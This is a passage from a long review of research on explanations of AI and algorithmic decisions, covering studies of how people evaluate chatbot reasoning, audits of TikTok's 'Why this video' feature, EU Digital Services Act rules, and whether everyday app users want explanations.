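| With a fabrication | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most participants missed the omissions. These are harder to notice than contradictions, which are visible on the screen, because the reader has to know that the missing step belongs there. Some participants may also not have counted an omission as an error because they thought the step was too obvious to mention. Omissions matter in practice because they were the most common fault Park and colleagues found in the reasoning of six AI models.

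People who agreed with the AI's judgment also tended to trust the system (a correlation of 0.82) and were somewhat less likely to report an error (−0.29). Park and colleagues conclude that people judge reasoning largely by whether they like its outcome. But participants answered the question about errors first, so some may have disagreed because they had found a fault. Faults can reduce agreement, since adding a contradiction lowered the average by 0.7 points. Park and colleagues accept that their results don't prove that agreement makes people less attentive.

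The wording of the reasoning also affected how often participants reported errors. They did so in 50.4% of cases when it contained words like "might" and "perhaps", 47.0% when the wording was neutral, and 40.5% when it contained words like "definitely" and "obvious". Agreement and trust hardly changed. The error percentages seem to include cases with sound reasoning, because they average 46%, far below the 58% average for the three kinds of faulty reasoning. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors, whether or not the reasoning contained any.

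### When the reader knows more than the AI

A reader sometimes has reason to overrule an AI because it lacks an important fact. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) describes an experiment that created this situation for 752 people who played hiring managers. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 candidates, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. They first decided alone, then saw an AI model's recommendation (from Gemini 2.5 Pro) and made a final decision.

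For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. One group saw only the message "AI is thinking" before each recommendation. A second group read one reason for the recommendation, and a third group read three. A typical reason was that the company had once turned down someone with the same experience and a better education.

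| | No reasons | One reason | Three reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI when they knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

The formula that determined the right decisions gave personality fit the most weight, at 1.5 per point, against 1.2 for experience and 1 for education. Two candidates with the same education and experience could therefore deserve opposite decisions if one scored 1 for personality fit and the other 5. The AI could not distinguish between them, so anyone who followed its advice on both would get one wrong.

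Decisions can get better or worse when people agree with an AI more often. In a yes-or-no choice, a person is right after following good advice or overruling bad advice. In an invented example, an AI is right about 70 of 100 candidates, and a manager overrules it in 18 of the 30 cases where it is wrong and 5 of the 70 where it is right. The manager agrees with the AI 77 times and makes 65 + 18 = 83 correct decisions. If reading the AI's reasons leads the manager to overrule it four fewer times, agreement rises to 81. Correct decisions fall to 79 if the AI was wrong in those four cases, but rise to 87 if it was right.

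The accuracy figures are therefore more informative than the agreement figures. People who read reasons gained less from the extra rating, which suggests that they sometimes followed the AI when they should have used what they knew. But part of the difference comes from their higher starting accuracy. With the same information as the AI, they were slightly more accurate than people who read no reasons, because the AI was better at the task and they followed it more often. Their smaller gain doesn't by itself show that they ended up making worse decisions.

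The texts were also more one-sided than a real trace. Chen and colleagues note that raw reasoning contains self-checks and signs of doubt. To make it short enough to read, they had a language model rewrite it as reasons supporting the final decision. The rewritten texts resemble a chatbot's summary in form, but a summary that kept the doubts might have a different effect.

### The format people prefer

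*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compares six formats for displaying a model's reasoning. The 50 participants, recruited in university classes, read GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic or general knowledge. The researchers used only problems that the model had solved correctly in all six formats, and then added a single error to some of the solutions.

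The examples in the table show how each format might look for an invented problem: "A baker fills four trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30. How many are left?" A false alarm means someone reported an error in a correct solution. The last column gives the share of faulty solutions in which people picked the step with the error.

| Format | Example | Preferred by | False alarms | Found the error |
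|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | "18 rolls." | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Step by step | "4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 30 = 18." | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common of several attempts | "4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 30 = 18. Four of five attempts agree." | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | "Plan: find the total, subtract the sales. 48 − 30 = 18." | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Smaller questions | "How many rolls in all? 48. How many after the sales? 18." | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
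| General template | "Left = made − sold. 48 − 30 = 18." | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

People were best at finding errors when the reasoning was shown as plain steps, which also led to the fewest false alarms. A plan followed by a solution was among the worst formats for finding errors. It was the most popular format, but by only two votes, and plain steps tied for second place, so people did not clearly prefer an unhelpful format.

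The gap is wider for confidence. When asked which format made them most confident in a decision, 16 people chose the plan, 15 chose the smaller questions and only four chose the plain steps. A plan may give people confidence because it makes a solution look organized, even when a calculation further down contains an error. Participants were better at judging which format made errors easy to notice. Sixteen chose the plain steps, more than chose any other format.

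The percentages come from few answers. Each person looked for errors in six versions of a single problem, some correct and some faulty. A false-alarm rate of 7.7% could be two people out of 26, and 20.8% could be five out of 24. People who had already seen a correct version could also use it to find the error in a faulty one. For the general-knowledge problems, the researchers added errors only to the smaller questions and the template, so the test was not quite the same for every format.

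### Thinking as a sign of care or expertise

Some chatbots also display statements about their intentions, such as "I aim to be supportive", which contain no reasoning about the problem. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) studied how such statements change people's view of a chatbot. Each of the 234 participants told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a recent situation that had upset them, and the chatbot gave one brief suggestion for each.

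For five seconds before the suggestion, one group saw a "thinking" text with promises of empathy and a safe environment. A second group saw one with promises of expert guidance and reliable knowledge, and a third saw none. The instructions for writing the suggestion were the same for all groups, and the "thinking" text was not used to write it.

| Average rating | Supportive text | Expert text | No text |
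|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy (0–100) | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.2 |

Compared with no text, the supportive text significantly raised ratings of empathy and warmth, and the expert text raised ratings of understanding and trust. Ratings of competence did not differ significantly. Neither text explained how the chatbot had arrived at its advice, yet one participant took the expert text as confirmation that the advice drew on reliable sources, though the chatbot had consulted none. In this respect the texts worked like placebic explanations.

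The texts could also backfire. Some participants found the supportive text patronizing or fake, and others expected detailed advice after reading a promising text and were disappointed by a generic suggestion. The group without a text also had no five-second thinking display, so part of the effect may come from the pause, which several people took as a sign of effort. The pause can't explain the differences between the supportive and expert texts, because both came with it. On the emotional responsiveness part of the empathy scale, the supportive text scored 49 and the expert text 39, a significant difference.

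### How often users question an answer

In these experiments, people had to judge or rate the AI, but ordinary users can move on without doing either. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined what ordinary users do, using 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from two public collections that run up to October 2025. In about three quarters of these pairs, the answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's reply engaged with it.

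A language model sorted these replies into three types. In a check, the user asks for a source, a reason or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?" In a challenge, the user disputes the answer or offers a correction. All other replies count as accepting the answer. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these cases, or about 22% of all replies in the study.

Users questioned some kinds of answers more often than others:

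- When an answer contained a partial refusal, the ratio of checks to acceptances was 1.83 times as high as otherwise, and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 2.09 times as high.
- Disclaimers went with more checks (1.47 times) and more challenges (1.67 times).
- Expressions of uncertainty went with slightly more checks (1.10 times) and challenges (1.04 times).
- When the record included reasoning text, challenges were more common (1.28 times), but the result for checks was unclear.

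Such features predicted the user's next move only slightly better than chance. The topic, the type of request and how far the conversation had gone predicted it a little better. In technical help, users checked more but challenged less when the chatbot expressed uncertainty, perhaps because someone fixing a computer can respond to "this might be the driver" with another question. Questioning was also concentrated in some conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, the top tenth had a check or challenge in more than 70% of those exchanges.

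Records like these show what users typed, but not what they believed or did elsewhere. Someone who opened a link and confirmed the answer before continuing would count as accepting it, just like someone who never doubted it. The records also don't show whether a challenge was right. The study includes only answers that got a reply, so it misses people who left after a bad answer. The figures don't show that disclaimers or reasoning text cause doubt, because both may appear more often when a question is difficult or an answer is poor. The sorting is also imperfect. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the checks and 92% of the challenges the model identified, but nobody measured how many it missed.

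### Alternatives to showing reasoning

These studies don't show that chatbots should hide their reasoning. In the moral judgment study, everyone saw some reasoning, so the results can't show whether people would have done better without it. The hiring managers who saw no reasons still agreed with the AI in 77.3% of the cases where they had more information than it did, and reasons helped slightly when both had the same information. In the comparison of formats, people found errors far more often in plain steps than in direct answers. Young found that traces often include influences that the visible answer omits, so hiding them would also deprive developers and auditors of useful information.

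A chatbot could also show its sources. Biswas and Lin give the example "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." With a link to the notice, the user can check the date in seconds, however the model produced the sentence. Explanations were useful in Vasconcelos's mazes because they allowed this kind of easy check.

Chatbots mention evidence much more often than they link to it. A phrase such as "experts say" sounds like a source but gives the user nothing to open. Of the answers that users engaged with, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, and 1.33% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because only about two thirds of the appeals that Biswas and Lin checked by hand were genuine. The records may also be missing some links that users saw, which would make the second figure too low.

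A link also doesn't guarantee that the source supports the answer. Biswas and Lin cite one experiment in which access to sources helped people spot wrong answers, and another in which citations increased trust even though the sources only weakly supported the answers. The source may not even exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US court punished lawyers who had submitted court rulings invented by an AI system.

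The moral judgment study gives some support for marking uncertainty, because people reported more errors when the wording was cautious. But the researchers had assigned the wording at random, so a "perhaps" was as likely to appear in sound reasoning as in faulty reasoning. The cautious wording may have made people more watchful, but they couldn't use it to locate the errors. A note such as "I couldn't confirm this date" would be more useful if it appeared only beside doubtful claims. In the real conversations, 62% of the answers from the chatbot Grok contained expressions of uncertainty, which was too often to help users much in deciding which answers to check.

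Visible inconsistencies can also help readers, because people caught contradictions much more often than omissions. If a model reaches different answers on different attempts, showing the conflicting answers would give the reader something specific to examine. The format that reported how many attempts agreed was not a test of this idea, because it showed only the winning attempt. Summaries that leave out false starts and reversals may remove the clues that would make a reader suspicious.

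Another AI model could look for the omissions that people miss. Park and colleagues tried this and found that the result depended on the instructions. A model told only to look for errors found 31% of omissions. When given a list of error types, it found 79% but wrongly flagged 20% of the sound reasoning. When told to look specifically for omissions, it found 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning. Users would probably soon ignore a warning that appeared on so many sound answers.

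The simplest remedy would have been for the hiring managers to tell the AI about personality fit. Chatbots already allow something like this. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, users can add instructions while the model is still thinking. Chen and colleagues suggest studying such exchanges, but point out that users would first have to realize the AI lacks something they know, and then be able to put it into words.

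## A video feed: the reasons TikTok gives for its recommendations

Unlike a chatbot, a video app picks what to show before the user asks for anything. People may wonder why they were shown a video only when it seems odd. In December 2022, TikTok began giving reasons for videos in its main feed, "For You". The reasons were short and in plain language, but researchers later found some were false.

### How a feed ranks videos

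TikTok's guide to its recommendation system describes how the feed works. The system collects many videos that have passed moderation. For each one, it estimates how likely the user is to finish, skip, like, share or comment on it, follow its author, tap its soundtrack and so on. It combines these predictions into one score and sorts the videos by that score. It then replaces some of the top videos if they are too similar, for example because they use the same sound. Other rules apply during this process, such as one that ensures the feed includes creators from the user's region.

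The guide gives no formula, but the social network X, in a published overview of its own feed, describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted behaviors. For a user u and a video v, this means

score(u, v) = w₁ × p₁(u, v) + w₂ × p₂(u, v) + … + wₙ × pₙ(u, v),

where each p is the probability of one behavior and each w is the weight the company gives it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies tune their feeds to maximize outcomes such as the length of a session and how much users engage. In an invented example, two videos compete for the next place in the feed:

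| Predicted behavior | Weight | Pasta video | Football video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Like | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Comment | 4 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Skip | −1 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| **Score** | | **0.24** | **0.23** |

The pasta video ranks above the football video because the user is more likely to finish it and less likely to skip it, even though the football video does better on likes and comments. If the user then skips a different cooking video, and the pasta video's chances of being finished and of being skipped both move to 0.35, its score falls to 0.14 and the football video comes first.

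A faithful account of the pasta recommendation would have to cover every prediction and the inputs behind it. Those inputs include the user's past viewing, language and device, as well as other people's behavior. For example, if someone else engaged with two of the same videos as the user, the system may recommend a third video that person engaged with. The account would also have to cover the videos the system didn't choose, and it could be out of date after one swipe.

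Some recommendations have little to do with the user's known interests. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) analyzed viewing histories donated by 347 TikTok users. They counted a recommendation as personalized if it was connected to the user's earlier activity, for instance by sharing a hashtag with a video the user had recently liked. Between 30% and 50% of the first thousand videos met this test. They treat the others as exploration, in which the system tries out topics the user might like. An accurate reason for such a video would be that TikTok was testing whether the user would watch it.

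### The 2024 audit of "Why this video"

TikTok's *Learn why a video is recommended For You* (2022) told users to open the share panel and tap a question mark labeled "Why this video". The possible reasons included the user's own activity (watching, liking, sharing, commenting or searching), the accounts they followed, and whether a video was recent or popular in their region. Social Media Today noted that the message said only that the reasons "may include" those listed.

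Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) checked these reasons in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* using sockpuppets, which are accounts run by a program that imitates a person. According to Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, the audit compared accounts that liked videos, shared them, followed their creators or did none of these things. Mousavi and colleagues collected a large set of recommended videos, along with TikTok's explanations where it gave any. They assessed the explanations' accuracy and completeness by comparing them with what the accounts had done and with the descriptive data (metadata) attached to each video.

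Suppose TikTok recommends a dance video to an account that has liked ten others and never commented on anything. The explanation "You liked similar videos" fits the account's history, but "You commented on similar videos" is false. An explanation that mentions only the video's popularity may be true but incomplete.

Mousavi and colleagues found that the explanations always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". Many explanations also didn't fit the accounts' behavior. One account that had never commented received the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos TikTok recommended to it.

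If the pasta and football videos are both popular, popularity doesn't explain why TikTok recommended one rather than the other, so an explanation that gives only generic reasons is close to placebic. For a new account with no history, though, popularity may be the main reason.

The false reason could do more harm, because people may act on it. Someone who wanted fewer pasta videos might stop commenting on them, when TikTok was recommending them because the person watched them to the end.

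### What an outside audit can establish

The audit can't show how the false reason came about, but TikTok's descriptions of its system suggest some possibilities. The system predicts whether a user will comment, so a high prediction may have triggered a sentence about past comments. It also uses other people's behavior, so the comments may have come from users with similar histories. Or the app may have recorded only that some kind of activity mattered and then chosen the wrong wording, since TikTok's announcement groups watching, liking and commenting as a single type of reason. In all these cases, the false sentence would stem from something that did influence the recommendation. But the app may also have picked reasons from a list after the ranking was finished, in which case the sentence would be unrelated to why the video was recommended.

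Mousavi and colleagues could prove the reason false without access to TikTok's model because the reason was about the account's past activity, all of which they controlled. It is much harder to show that a true reason, such as a video's popularity, is also why the model recommended the video.

The 34% comes from one account, so it isn't an error rate for TikTok's explanations in general. It also doesn't show how often real users saw false reasons. Most people who have ever left a comment would find the sentence hard to dispute because it doesn't name the similar videos.

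Collecting the explanations may also have changed which videos the accounts received. The explanations were in the share panel, and a later audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), avoided pressing "Share" because TikTok might treat it as a sign of interest. But a change in the feed can't explain why TikTok gave a reason that refers to comments nobody made.

TikTok had promised to make the explanations more detailed. But when Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) returned to the subject in *Beyond the Checkbox*, the features documented in the audit were gone. The researchers don't say why. A joint venture also took over the app in the United States on 22 January 2026, according to TikTok's report to the state of California. The audit therefore describes the feature as it was, which may not be what users see now.

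Even the broad facts about the feed can change. Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier audits of what personalizes TikTok's recommendations, though not the audit of its explanations. In one of the original audits, following an account had the strongest effect. In early 2025, watching videos had the strongest effect, which grew when accounts watched a video for longer or more than once. TikTok may not be responsible for the whole difference, because the "follow" button didn't seem to work on the website and measuring the effects differently could reverse the findings. Even if a message such as "You follow similar accounts" was once accurate, it could have named the main influence in one year and a minor one a few years later.

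### How users rate the messages

Facebook gave users reasons before TikTok did. It introduced "Why am I seeing this ad?" in 2014, according to *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024). The message lists the advertiser's choices, such as location or interests, and since 2023 it has also listed the user's activity that influenced the ad. According to *Context-Aware Visualization for Explainable AI Recommendations in Social Media* (2025), X explained only ads, while Instagram also explained posts but not its short videos. The explanations were general and gave all users the same basic kind of reasoning.

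In *Understanding the “Why”*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to judge the explanations that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X give. The participants read short descriptions of situations and rated how clear and understandable each explanation was, whether they could act on it, and how much trust, satisfaction and skepticism it produced.

People with more algorithmic literacy, meaning a better understanding of how such systems work, gave higher ratings. Their literacy mattered more than the platform or the style of explanation. Participants were generally satisfied with the explanations, but many doubted that platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work. Alam and colleagues conclude that better design won't be enough and that users also need to learn how to interpret explanations.

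The experiment only partly supports this conclusion. Participants already differed in how well they understood algorithms, and those who understood them better may also differ in other ways that affect their ratings. The result therefore doesn't show that teaching the others would change their minds. Participants also couldn't judge whether the explanations were accurate. In a vignette, "You commented on similar videos" sounds equally reasonable whether or not it is true, because readers can't compare it with their own history. The skeptical participants were right to be cautious about accuracy.

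### Reasons or control

Some people who complain about a feed already know why it shows them something. In interviews for *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025), a Facebook user described watching a slightly adult video and then getting more of the same, which was "very uncomfortable". This person had a good explanation and needed a way to stop the videos. Another participant wanted both more openness about where recommendations come from and more control over personal data.

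TikTok lets users filter out keywords, reset their feed or mark a video "Not interested". In November 2025 it added a slider for the amount of AI-generated content, according to eWeek's *TikTok Gives Users More Control Over AI Videos* (2025). Meta says that "Show more" and "Show less" on Facebook temporarily change a post's ranking score.

Kaplan and colleagues tested how well "Not interested" works. They ran TikTok's app on simulated Android phones and trained each account on cooking, fitness or sports betting. Each account searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results, then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. On-topic videos made up 44.5% of these 200 for the cooking and betting accounts and 38% for the fitness accounts. In the feeds of accounts that skipped everything, 8.5% of videos were about cooking, 1.5% about fitness and 1.5%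 about sports betting.

The researchers then copied the trained accounts by recording the data that the app had sent to TikTok about the videos watched and sending it again from new accounts. The copies received about as many cooking videos as the originals. Because the accounts had the same history, any later difference beyond chance had to come from what each account did next.

In a first test, two copies kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two marked them "Not interested" after watching. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the copies that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that used the button. The last figure did not differ significantly from that of an account with no known interests. The true shares were probably somewhat higher, because the language model that sorted the videos missed about a fifth of the cooking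 videos in a check against human judgments.

The main experiment had five runs per topic. After 200 videos of skipping or pressing the button, some accounts resumed watching the topic while their copies continued to reject it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when the account that resumed watching received significantly more on-topic videos than its copy.

| Topic | Button worked better than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after using the button |
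|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The unwanted videos returned because the accounts had started watching them again, not simply because time had passed. A feed should respond this way when someone has regained an interest in cooking. But if someone trying to give up gambling watches a betting video in a weak moment, the feed can start recommending more of them, even though that person had earlier said no to them.

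The differences between topics are uncertain because each topic had five runs. The simulated accounts were also more persistent than most people, since they rejected every on-topic video they recognized and had no other interests. Kaplan and colleagues accept that real users may find the button disappointing even though it has a measurable effect. Users may also miss the button, because it appears only in the share menu or after a long press on the video.

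Users can test a control by pressing the button and seeing whether the videos stop. They can't test a reason such as "You commented on similar videos" so easily. But they still need reasons, because someone who doesn't know that watching to the end counts as interest may keep undoing the effect of pressing "Not interested". With a reason such as "You watched six pasta videos to the end this week" and a button to discount those videos, users would know what to change and be able to change it. Comparing two copies of an account, one with those six videos in its history and one without, could then show whether the reason was faithful. If both copies received just as many pasta videos, the reason would be wrong.

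### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, covers recommender systems and applies to all online platforms, not only the largest (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A platform must set out the "main parameters" of its system in its terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options for changing them. According to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the platform must explain why it suggests certain information, including at least the most significant criteria. The law firm Freshfields adds that platforms must cover the parameters' relative importance but needn't list every parameter.

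A platform can meet this duty with a single text for all users. It might tell them that watch history counts for more than location, which is useful but doesn't tell a user which part of their history led to the pasta video. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) makes the same distinction between how a system works in general, which Article 27 covers, and individual advertisements. For each ad, Article 26 requires meaningful information about the main parameters that determined who would see it. A user can therefore learn why an ad reached them, but Article 27 gives them no similar right for an ordinary video, or to an explanation like the one CK could demand of her credit score. TikTok could probably withdraw "Why this video" without breaching Article 27.

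The Act is more specific about the control users must have. If a platform offers options for its recommendations, users must be able to reach them directly and easily. Under Article 38, the largest platforms must also offer a version of the feed that doesn't rely on profiling (using personal data to infer what someone likes).

Independent auditors must check every year whether the largest platforms comply. Solarova and colleagues compared the first reports, from 2024, and found that auditors had tested the same duty in different ways. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the options influenced the recommendations, but didn't report by how much. Facebook and Instagram's auditors confirmed that users could find and change the options. TikTok's auditors wrote that they could not determine whether its options had altered the recommendations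 appropriately throughout the period, because they lacked evidence about all the changes to the system.

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to add weeks-long tests with automated accounts, which could show whether a setting keeps working as the system learns. Such tests take a lot of work. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months repeating earlier TikTok audits, partly because the site had changed so much that they had to rewrite the software.

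## Everyday apps: when people want no explanation

When an app shows someone a pasta video they don't want, they can swipe past it. Ordinary apps make many other automatic choices where mistakes are just as minor, such as naming a bird or sorting an email. Before designing an explanation for these choices, a developer has to find out whether users want one.

Merlin is a phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 of its users for about an hour each. The group ranged from people who knew nothing about birds to people who worked with them, and from people who didn't know Merlin used AI to people who built AI systems. All but one used the app at least once a week.

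The researchers first showed participants a list of possible questions about the app's AI, such as what data it had learned from or why it had named one bird rather than another. For every question, most or all participants said they already knew the answer or were curious about it. The interviewers then asked how much effort they would make to find out. One participant wouldn't go "tremendously out of" their way, and nine others felt much the same. Some would read an explanation if it was easy to find, but one preferred not to "ruin the mystique". Only people who worked with AI or had an exceptional interest in birds wanted to go further, for instance by contacting the developers.

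When the conversation turned to using the app, all 20 wanted information that would help them get better results. Eight asked to see how confident Merlin was, so that they could tell a reliable identification from a guess. Another suggested a vaguer answer, such as "some kind of wren", when the app was unsure. Several birds often sing at once, so one person wanted the app to mark where in a recording it detected each species. They made these requests before seeing any sample explanations, although the list of questions may have influenced what they asked for.

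Kim and colleagues then showed them three real identifications, one right and two wrong. They had no access to Merlin's model, so they invented four kinds of explanation for each:

- a heat map of the photo;
- examples, which were the most similar photos in the training data;
- concepts, which were words for features that counted for or against a species, such as a long beak;
- prototypes, which matched parts of the user's photo with similar parts of other photos.

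Participants preferred the concepts and prototypes because these point to parts such as a beak or a wing, as birdwatchers do when they explain an identification. One participant asked of the heat maps and examples, "Does it make you take a different photo?" A colored patch over a bird's head doesn't show whether the picture was too dark or taken from a bad angle. Another participant had learned that Merlin worked best with well-lit photos taken from the side, and brightened dark pictures before uploading them. The advice "Try a photo from the side" would have saved this person a lot of experimenting. Such advice is a kind of counterfactual, and users can act on it because a photo is easy to change, unlike a loan applicant's age.

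Fourteen of the 20 also hoped the explanations would teach them to identify birds without the app. For that, an explanation has to be accurate about birds, and its faithfulness to the model matters less. If the model told two species apart by the trees behind them, a faithful explanation would be a poor guide to identifying the birds. Kim and colleagues think people wanted to learn from Merlin because it identifies birds better than most of its users do. People have no such reason to learn from face recognition on a phone, because they can already recognize their own faces.

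The participants came mostly from online groups for birdwatchers and AI specialists, so typical users are probably less curious about the technology. They also only described what they would do with invented explanations, so the study doesn't show whether they would open real ones on a walk.

### Doing without an explanation

In *Explainable AI for Daily Scenarios from End-Users’ Perspective*, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied more than one app and found that people do not naturally accept explanations from the AI they use in daily life. The researchers say designers should support people's choice not to use explanations, and they discuss other ways of dealing with ambiguous results. The people who did seek explanations wanted ones that fitted their situation and helped them adapt to AI systems.

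A related study, *"Good" XAI Design*, asked 87 people about explanations in everyday situations. The participants cared most about being able to understand the explanations. According to a summary by AI-ALOE, a US research institute, contrastive explanations often had negative effects. This finding can still fit Miller's account of how people explain things, because a contrast helps only someone who has an alternative in mind. A person who is content with a song recommendation may not want to read why the app didn't choose a different song.

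Sometimes a simpler aid can replace an explanation. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023), in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, note that people often ignore explanations, much as they skip privacy policies. They suggest that it may be enough to tell users about a system's limits or let them try it out. Some Merlin users had tested the app on their own by playing it imitations of birds, or by removing the location from a photo to see whether the answer changed. Such a trial runs the real model, so the result can't misrepresent what the model does in that case.

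Unneeded explanations can also do harm. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that explanations can cause stress, increase mental effort and reduce trust by revealing flaws in a system that users had thought flawless. A loss of trust is no reason to hide a serious flaw, but the extra effort is a drawback when the app is working well. Explanations can also persuade people of the wrong answer, as happened with the loan assistant. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on research with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. The research suggests that people may make worse decisions when an AI system gives reasons than when it only makes a recommendation.

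### Three motives for wanting to know

*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) is a position paper that uses the psychology of information seeking to explain why people open some explanations and ignore others. It has no experiment of its own and builds on a theory by Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein, who hold that people weigh whether information will help them act, how it will make them feel and whether it will improve their understanding. People seek information when they expect it to be good for them in these ways, avoid it when they expect it to be bad, and are indifferent when they expect no effect.

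The table applies the theory to some invented cases:

| Question | Reason to open an explanation | Reason to ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Will it help me act? | A birdwatcher can take another photo | The bird has flown away |
| How will it make me feel? | A runner expects praise for a faster time | A saver fears bad news about a pension |
| Will it improve my understanding? | A beginner wants to tell two wrens apart | An expert already knows the difference |

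People often misjudge the benefits of explanations. Someone may repeatedly ask a forecasting system why it predicts a bad outcome, believing that understanding the forecast will let them prevent the outcome. If the outcome is beyond their control, this is an illusion of control, and the explanations only take up time. Automation bias, or excessive trust in automated systems, has the opposite effect, because a user who thinks the system is usually right sees no point in reading its reasons.

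How people expect to feel can mislead them just as much. People tend to underestimate their own risks and to overestimate how much and how long bad news will upset them. With a financial planning assistant, the parts labeled "limitations" and "assumptions" most need checking, but Beretta and Rinzivillo describe a user who skips them because reading them would cause anxiety.

Someone who has used an assistant for weeks may overestimate how well they understand it and skip an explanation that would have corrected them. Confirmation bias affects people who do read explanations. If they already agree with a recommendation, they may study the reasons for it and pass over the caveats.

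These problems grow when an AI agent carries out a long task. An agent that explains every choice while drafting a document may give its user so much to read that the document never gets finished. Explaining the plan beforehand could also overload the user, while explaining afterwards comes too late to prevent a mistake. Beretta and Rinzivillo leave open the question of when it is best to explain.

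The theory can fit almost any behavior after the fact. If a user reads too many explanations, the cause may be an illusion of control, and if the same user reads too few, it may be automation bias. To test the theory, researchers would have to predict which explanations people will avoid.

### What people say and what they ask for

When researchers ask people directly, most say they want explanations. *Explainability for Embedding AI* (Weber, 2025) describes a survey in which demand for explanations was generally high for all 14 kinds of software, including navigation, online shopping, email and file management. *Quantifying the Demand for Explainability* (Weber, Hußmann and Eiband, 2021) gives detailed results from what appears to be the same survey. The 212 participants, who were 25 years old on average, rated statements such as "The system should justify its decisions and its output" from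 1 to 5.

Average demand for explanations was 3.6 for AI systems that participants already used and 4.3 for systems that were not yet widely available, such as self-driving cars and predictive policing. Demand did not differ significantly between the AI systems in use and traditional software. Weber and colleagues described 3.6, which is only a little above the middle of the scale, as medium. They also cite a 2012 study by Bunt and colleagues, in which people wanted explanations in only about 7% of instances.

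Few people ask for an explanation unprompted. Unterbusch, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, read 5,564 smartphone app reviews and found that 5.1% asked for one. The share ranged from none of 100 reviews for a fitness app to 15 of 100 for the McDonald's app. In nearly half of the requests, the writer's main complaint was something an explanation couldn't fix, such as a missing feature or a fault. Questions about an individual result, such as a credit score that rose by 10 points and then fell by 7, were only one of many kinds of request.

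In a survey for *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* by Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024), 84 people described what had confused or frustrated them about the last three programs they had used. The researchers identified 315 needs for explanation in the answers:

| Subject | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Using the program | 50.5% | How to sort emails into folders automatically |
| The program's behavior | 30.2% | Why a shared calendar showed no events |
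| Terms and special features | 8.6% | What "experimental sharpening" means |
| Privacy and security | 7.3% | Which personal data the program stores |
| Screen layout | 3.5% | Why buttons moved after an update |

Unexpected behavior accounted for 15.9% of all needs, while algorithms and their results, the subject of most research on explainable AI, accounted for only 4.8%. Many of the programs may have used little or no AI, so the share of needs about algorithms could be higher for a chatbot. The table still suggests that someone who wants an explanation of an app is more likely to need instructions than an account of how a model works.

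These figures measure different things, so they can't show exactly how far actual demand falls short of stated demand. Reviews miss people who looked up the answer or gave up, while a survey about confusing software encourages people to remember problems. But the way researchers ask clearly affects the result. Deters and colleagues describe a "why-not mentality", in which people accept any explanation a researcher offers because they see no downside. In real use, explanations take time and attention. Open questions avoid this problem, but they require people to imagine which explanations they would have wanted. Larger samples don't remove either bias, so both matter even for surveys like the one of over 500 people behind *XAIR* (2023), a guide to explanations in augmented-reality glasses.

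A better method is to record which explanations people request while they use a program. In an earlier study, Deters and other researchers made explanations available at every point in a program and tracked which ones people opened. This method gives people a reason to consider whether an explanation is worth the effort of opening it, but someone must first write an explanation for every part of the program.

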